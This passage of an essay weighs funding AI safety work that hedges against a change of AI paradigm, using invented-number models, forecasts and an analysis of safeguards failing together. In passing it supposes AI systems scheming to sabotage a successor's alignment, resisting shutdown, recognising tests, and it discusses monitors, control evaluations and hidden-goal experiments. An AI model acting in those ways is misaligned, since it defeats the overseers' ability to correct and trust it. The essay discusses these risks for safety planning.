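If the theory did mature, it might suit some new paradigms better than it suits language models. A regret bound describes a system that learns for as long as it runs, so the theory already covers continual learning. The bound applies to behaviour, so the system's reasoning doesn't have to be readable. Agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning are also closer to the theory's learners than a model that first learned to imitate people. But developers would have to prove that their system met the bound. The easiest way would be to build the system around an algorithm from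 the theory, and nobody knows whether such a system could be competitive.

### Who still works on it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved towards more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI's top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find another way forward.

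MIRI continued to support some technical research but closed its agent foundations team. Scott Garrabrant and others left to carry on independently. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't yet found money to continue. MIRI's decision counts against relying on the field as a hedge, because an organisation that had spent years on it concluded that time was too short, though this doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong.

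The work continues in small groups that depend on grants. Kosoy and Pathak both work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy is research lead. Kosoy is also doing a doctorate on the same research at the Technion in Israel. ARIA and Coefficient Giving supported Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper. The Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

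Language models are starting to make up for the shortage of people. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved most of the hardness results and the weaker regret bound themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √*T*. AI models also drafted the appendix of full proofs, which took many rounds of correction.

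## What a hedge against paradigm change is worth

Research can be worth funding as a hedge against paradigm change even if it helps less under the current paradigm. Theorems about ideal learners, for example, do little to make today's language models safer. How much funding such a hedge deserves depends on how likely a change is and on how much of its value each kind of research would keep after a change.

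Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can spend a budget on either of two kinds of research. Work specific to language models would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the paradigm holds and by 2 if it changes. Motivation-agnostic work would cut the risk by 5 points in both cases. If *p* is the chance of a change, the expected reductions are

language-model work = 10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 10 − 8*p*

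hedge = 5

The hedge is better when *p* is above 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

The hedge could have a hidden dependence on language models. Its monitor might need readable text, or its estimate of what the AI can do might come from tests that only suit language models. If a change of paradigm halves the hedge's value to 2.5 points, its expected reduction is 5 − 2.5*p*, and the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A funder who put the chance of change at 75 per cent and didn't know about the dependence would choose the hedge, expecting 5 points, when its expected reduction was really 3.1, compared with 4 for language-model work.

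The relevant *p* is the chance that the paradigm changes before anyone builds the AI that could cause the catastrophe. If language models become that dangerous in 2029 and something else replaces them in 2035, developers will need safeguards for language models first.

### Why it can make sense to fund both

So far the funder has had to put everything into one kind of research. But research usually has diminishing returns, because funders pick the most promising projects first. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that a field needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. Let L and H be what language-model work and the hedge would each achieve with the whole budget. If a share *h* goes to the hedge and the benefits add up, the total is

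L × √(1 − *h*) + H × √*h*

which is highest when *h* = H² / (H² + L²).

| Chance of change | L | H | Best share for the hedge | H with hidden dependence | Best share with hidden dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 20% |
| 20% | 8.4 | 5 | 26% | 4.5 | 22% |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 41% | 3.75 | 28% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 66% | 3 | 41% |

At a 20 per cent chance of a paradigm change, far below the threshold, the hedge should still get about a quarter of the money. But it should get a fifth even if the current paradigm were certain to hold, because it also works under that paradigm. At low probabilities, then, the argument for funding the hedge depends mostly on diminishing returns and only a little on the prospect of a new paradigm.

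Research that helps only after a change does much worse in the calculation. A theory worth 5 points after a change and nothing before it would have an expected value of 1 point at a 20 per cent chance of change, and its best share would be 1.4 per cent.

A single donor also has to consider what others fund. If 95 per cent of the total already goes to language-model work and the chance of a paradigm change is 20 per cent, the next pound does about 2.6 times as much good in the hedge as in language-model work. The square root is only a convenient assumption, and a different curve would give different shares.

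All of this assumes that money can buy progress in both fields. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* (2026) does a similar calculation about which kind of AI reaches superintelligence first. It argues that someone who thinks language models are unusually easy to align could reasonably work on making them more capable, so that they get there first. In its invented example, this reduces the risk by nearly 3 percentage points more than safety research on language models does. The example assumes that one brilliant person could shift any of the probabilities by a tenth, which the post describes as arbitrary. Many people already work on making language models more capable, so one more might make no difference. Making a different kind of AI safe might also be so hard that any effort would fail. The hedge would then be worth close to nothing, and the researchers working on it could have done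 something useful instead.

### How much language-model research would carry over

The estimate that language-model research keeps 2 points after a change may be too low. In 2026, some researchers on an alignment forum argued that much of this research would transfer to other kinds of AI, as long as those systems weren't wildly superhuman and people could still train them to do particular things.

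Some motivation-agnostic safety research would transfer directly to a new paradigm. Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, so developers could run many existing tests for dangerous abilities or scheming on a new system. Some interpretability tools might work too. Many of them break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at once. A general AI shouldn't need all its knowledge for any one task, whatever its design, so its activity may break up in the same way. Researchers could also repeat earlier experiments on the new system, with AI coding assistants doing much of the work. For example, researchers have trained language models to pursue a hidden goal and then had another team try to discover it.

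One precedent is Chris Olah's interpretability team, which studied image networks before it moved to transformers. Some observers think the team had to start almost from scratch. Others think it made fast progress because ideas carried over, such as looking for circuits (small groups of connected units that together carry out a recognisable computation).

Language-model research could also help indirectly, because language models will probably help build whatever replaces them. A scheming model could sabotage its successor's alignment, and one without hostile aims could still produce the slop that worries Wentworth. Research that makes language models honest and careful would therefore make their successors safer, and trustworthy models could help oversee them.

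There are several counterpoints to this argument. Work on chains of thought would transfer poorly to a system that doesn't write any. A bigger problem is that a new kind of AI may not generalise from its training the way language models do. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system, even if developers can run it unchanged. The hidden goals that researchers train into a new system might be unlike any it would develop by itself, and the system might be better than language models at recognising tests. Better-aligned language models might also speed up the development of their successors along with safety research.

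Indirect help also requires someone to ask for it. People could already be studying how to make agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning safe, but far more of them work on making such agents powerful. Cheap AI labour won't change that balance unless laboratories decide to use it for safety research.

Even a little transfer raises the hedge's threshold a lot. If language-model work kept 4 points after a change instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 62.5 to about 83 per cent. If it kept 5, the hedge would never be the better choice, and 2.5 would be enough to rule out a hedge with the hidden dependence. Existing tests probably won't be worth that much on their own, because knowing what a pass means on an unfamiliar system is much harder than running the test.

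### How likely is a change, and how soon?

Many of the safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the first human-level AI would be a larger language model with some new tweaks. Fewer thought reaching human-level AI would take bigger breakthroughs.

AI researchers in general were more sceptical. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, about two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and the survey's panel pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and continual learning. The result is weaker evidence for a paradigm change than it looks, because someone who thinks language models need better memory could give the same answer as someone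 who thinks they cannot lead to AGI. The survey also predates a year and a half of rapid progress.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image recognition, calls language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). By this he means systems that learn to predict physical events, not the descriptions that verifiers use in proofs. In October 2026, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours but nobody has built a fully self-driving car (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). He accepts, though, that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. An AI that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not it can drive. Even if LeCun is right about the next breakthrough, language models could still be the first systems that need very strong safeguards.

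The blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if LeCun is right, people shouldn't expect much delay. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long in the future as it has lasted so far. Transformers were nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He expects an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in sixteen years. He also gives the smaller advance a 25 per cent chance of coming within three years, and the larger one the same chance of coming within five.

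A simple formula gives the same figures, after rounding:

chance of a change within *t* years = *t* / (*t* + age of the current paradigm)

For transformers, that makes the chance 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 5/14, or 36 per cent, within five. It reaches the hedge's 62.5 per cent threshold after 15 years, and the 91 per cent threshold for a hedge with the hidden dependence after 90. So a funder who accepted Alexander's rule and could back only one kind of research would choose research on language models, unless dangerous AI was at least 15 years away.

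The rule is very crude, because the answer depends on which advance the time is counted from. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 would put the next advance of that size only two years away. Alexander regards his estimates as upper limits, since far more people now work on AI and AI systems will increasingly help them.

His argument about delay is more relevant to a hedge. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so they could train a large version of a new design almost immediately. He expects laboratories to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, then make progress at the old rate again. Safety researchers would have very little time to respond and would have to rely mostly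 on work they had already done.

For now, scaling seems to work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text they haven't seen, before any fine-tuning. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability the model gave the correct next token), so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that, after an upgrade, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent.

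Raschka (2026) takes the figures as support for his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply from GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the improvement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

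If the improvement is real, laboratories have less reason to abandon language models soon. But the improvement could also hasten a paradigm change. Pachocki warns that AI systems doing research could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He wants laboratories to agree on limits that they won't pass until they can monitor AI better, perhaps with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

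Pachocki's proposal suggests that developers could lose readable reasoning while still building language models. Pretraining on human text might last much longer than readable reasoning. A funder therefore needs a separate *p* for each assumption that a safety method relies on, because a single forecast of "paradigm change" could be badly wrong for a particular method.

### When safeguards fail together

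Laboratories plan to use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

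Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Six could fail if AI systems generalised from their alignment training in dangerous ways. Four, including debate and weak-to-strong generalization, could fail if capabilities became extreme or jumped suddenly. Dung and Mai acknowledge that the analysis is exploratory. It covers only training and design, not monitoring and control, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently.

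A safeguard that fails for different reasons can be worth having even if it is less reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has three safeguards, and a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Under the current paradigm, each fails independently 10 per cent of the time. After a change, each fails 50 per cent of the time. If the chance of a change is 20 per cent, the overall risk is

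0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.0258

or about 2.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the change. Now the developer replaces one safeguard with a hedge that fails 20 per cent of the time under either paradigm:

0.8 × 0.1² × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 0.0116

The new safeguard is half as reliable today, but it cuts the total risk by more than half. This is a better argument for a hedge than adding up the benefits of separate fields, because it depends less on a paradigm change being likely.

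The hedge works only if its methods fail for different reasons, but motivation-agnostic methods share some assumptions. Control evaluations, trusted weaker monitors and guaranteed safe AI all need a fairly good estimate of how capable the system is. A sudden jump in capability could make all those estimates wrong at once, so a funder who had spread money across the three would be less diversified than it seemed.

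All of these methods also help only if developers use them. Dung and Mai count it as a separate failure mode when a safety method makes systems noticeably worse, since developers may then skip it. This problem might be more serious after a paradigm change, when many developers are racing to exploit a new idea.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If language models began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to training agents that satisfy POST. Such a method might go unused for years, which makes it hard to fund, and somebody would have to keep testing it on new systems so that it stayed ready.

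### Whether theory can be ready in time

An unfinished theory gives no protection. Suppose agent foundations research would reduce the risk by the full 5 points if researchers finished it in time, and they have a 40 per cent chance of doing so. Its expected value is then 2 points, the same as language-model work keeps after a change, so it would be no better than language-model work even if a change were certain.

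Researchers have a better chance of finishing if the current paradigm lasts. By Alexander's rule, transformers have a 9/19 (about 47 per cent) chance of lasting another ten years, so a theory that took ten years would have a slightly better than even chance of arriving too late.

Unfinished theory may still have some use. In 1918, Emmy Noether proved that symmetries in the laws of classical physics imply conserved quantities, such as energy. Physicists could not apply her original proof to quantum mechanics, but the principle still held, and principles like it helped them find the new laws. Agent foundations researchers hope to find ideas that will also remain useful after a paradigm change, but nobody will know whether they have until the paradigm changes.

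AI could shorten the wait. GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bounds. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If he is right, AI can already help prove theorems far harder than most that safety theorists need.

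But proofs may not be the main bottleneck. If a theory needed seven years of work on proofs and three on finding the right definitions, AI that made proofs twenty times faster would cut the total from ten years to about 3.4. Even instant proofs would leave the three years spent on definitions. People would still have to decide what to prove, as with the Signal proofs.

AI would also bring the next paradigm closer. If the theory needs ten years of work and the next paradigm needs five, speeding up both tenfold would make the theory six months late instead of five years late. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this will keep pace with the full potential acceleration in pretraining. Capability researchers have a big advantage because they can measure whether a model's predictions improved, while nobody has a comparable way to score how good a definition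 is.

Theorists could leave many of the proofs to future AI systems and concentrate now on definitions and hidden assumptions. They may be tempted to do the opposite, because the work AI does badly will look slow and expensive next to the work it does well.
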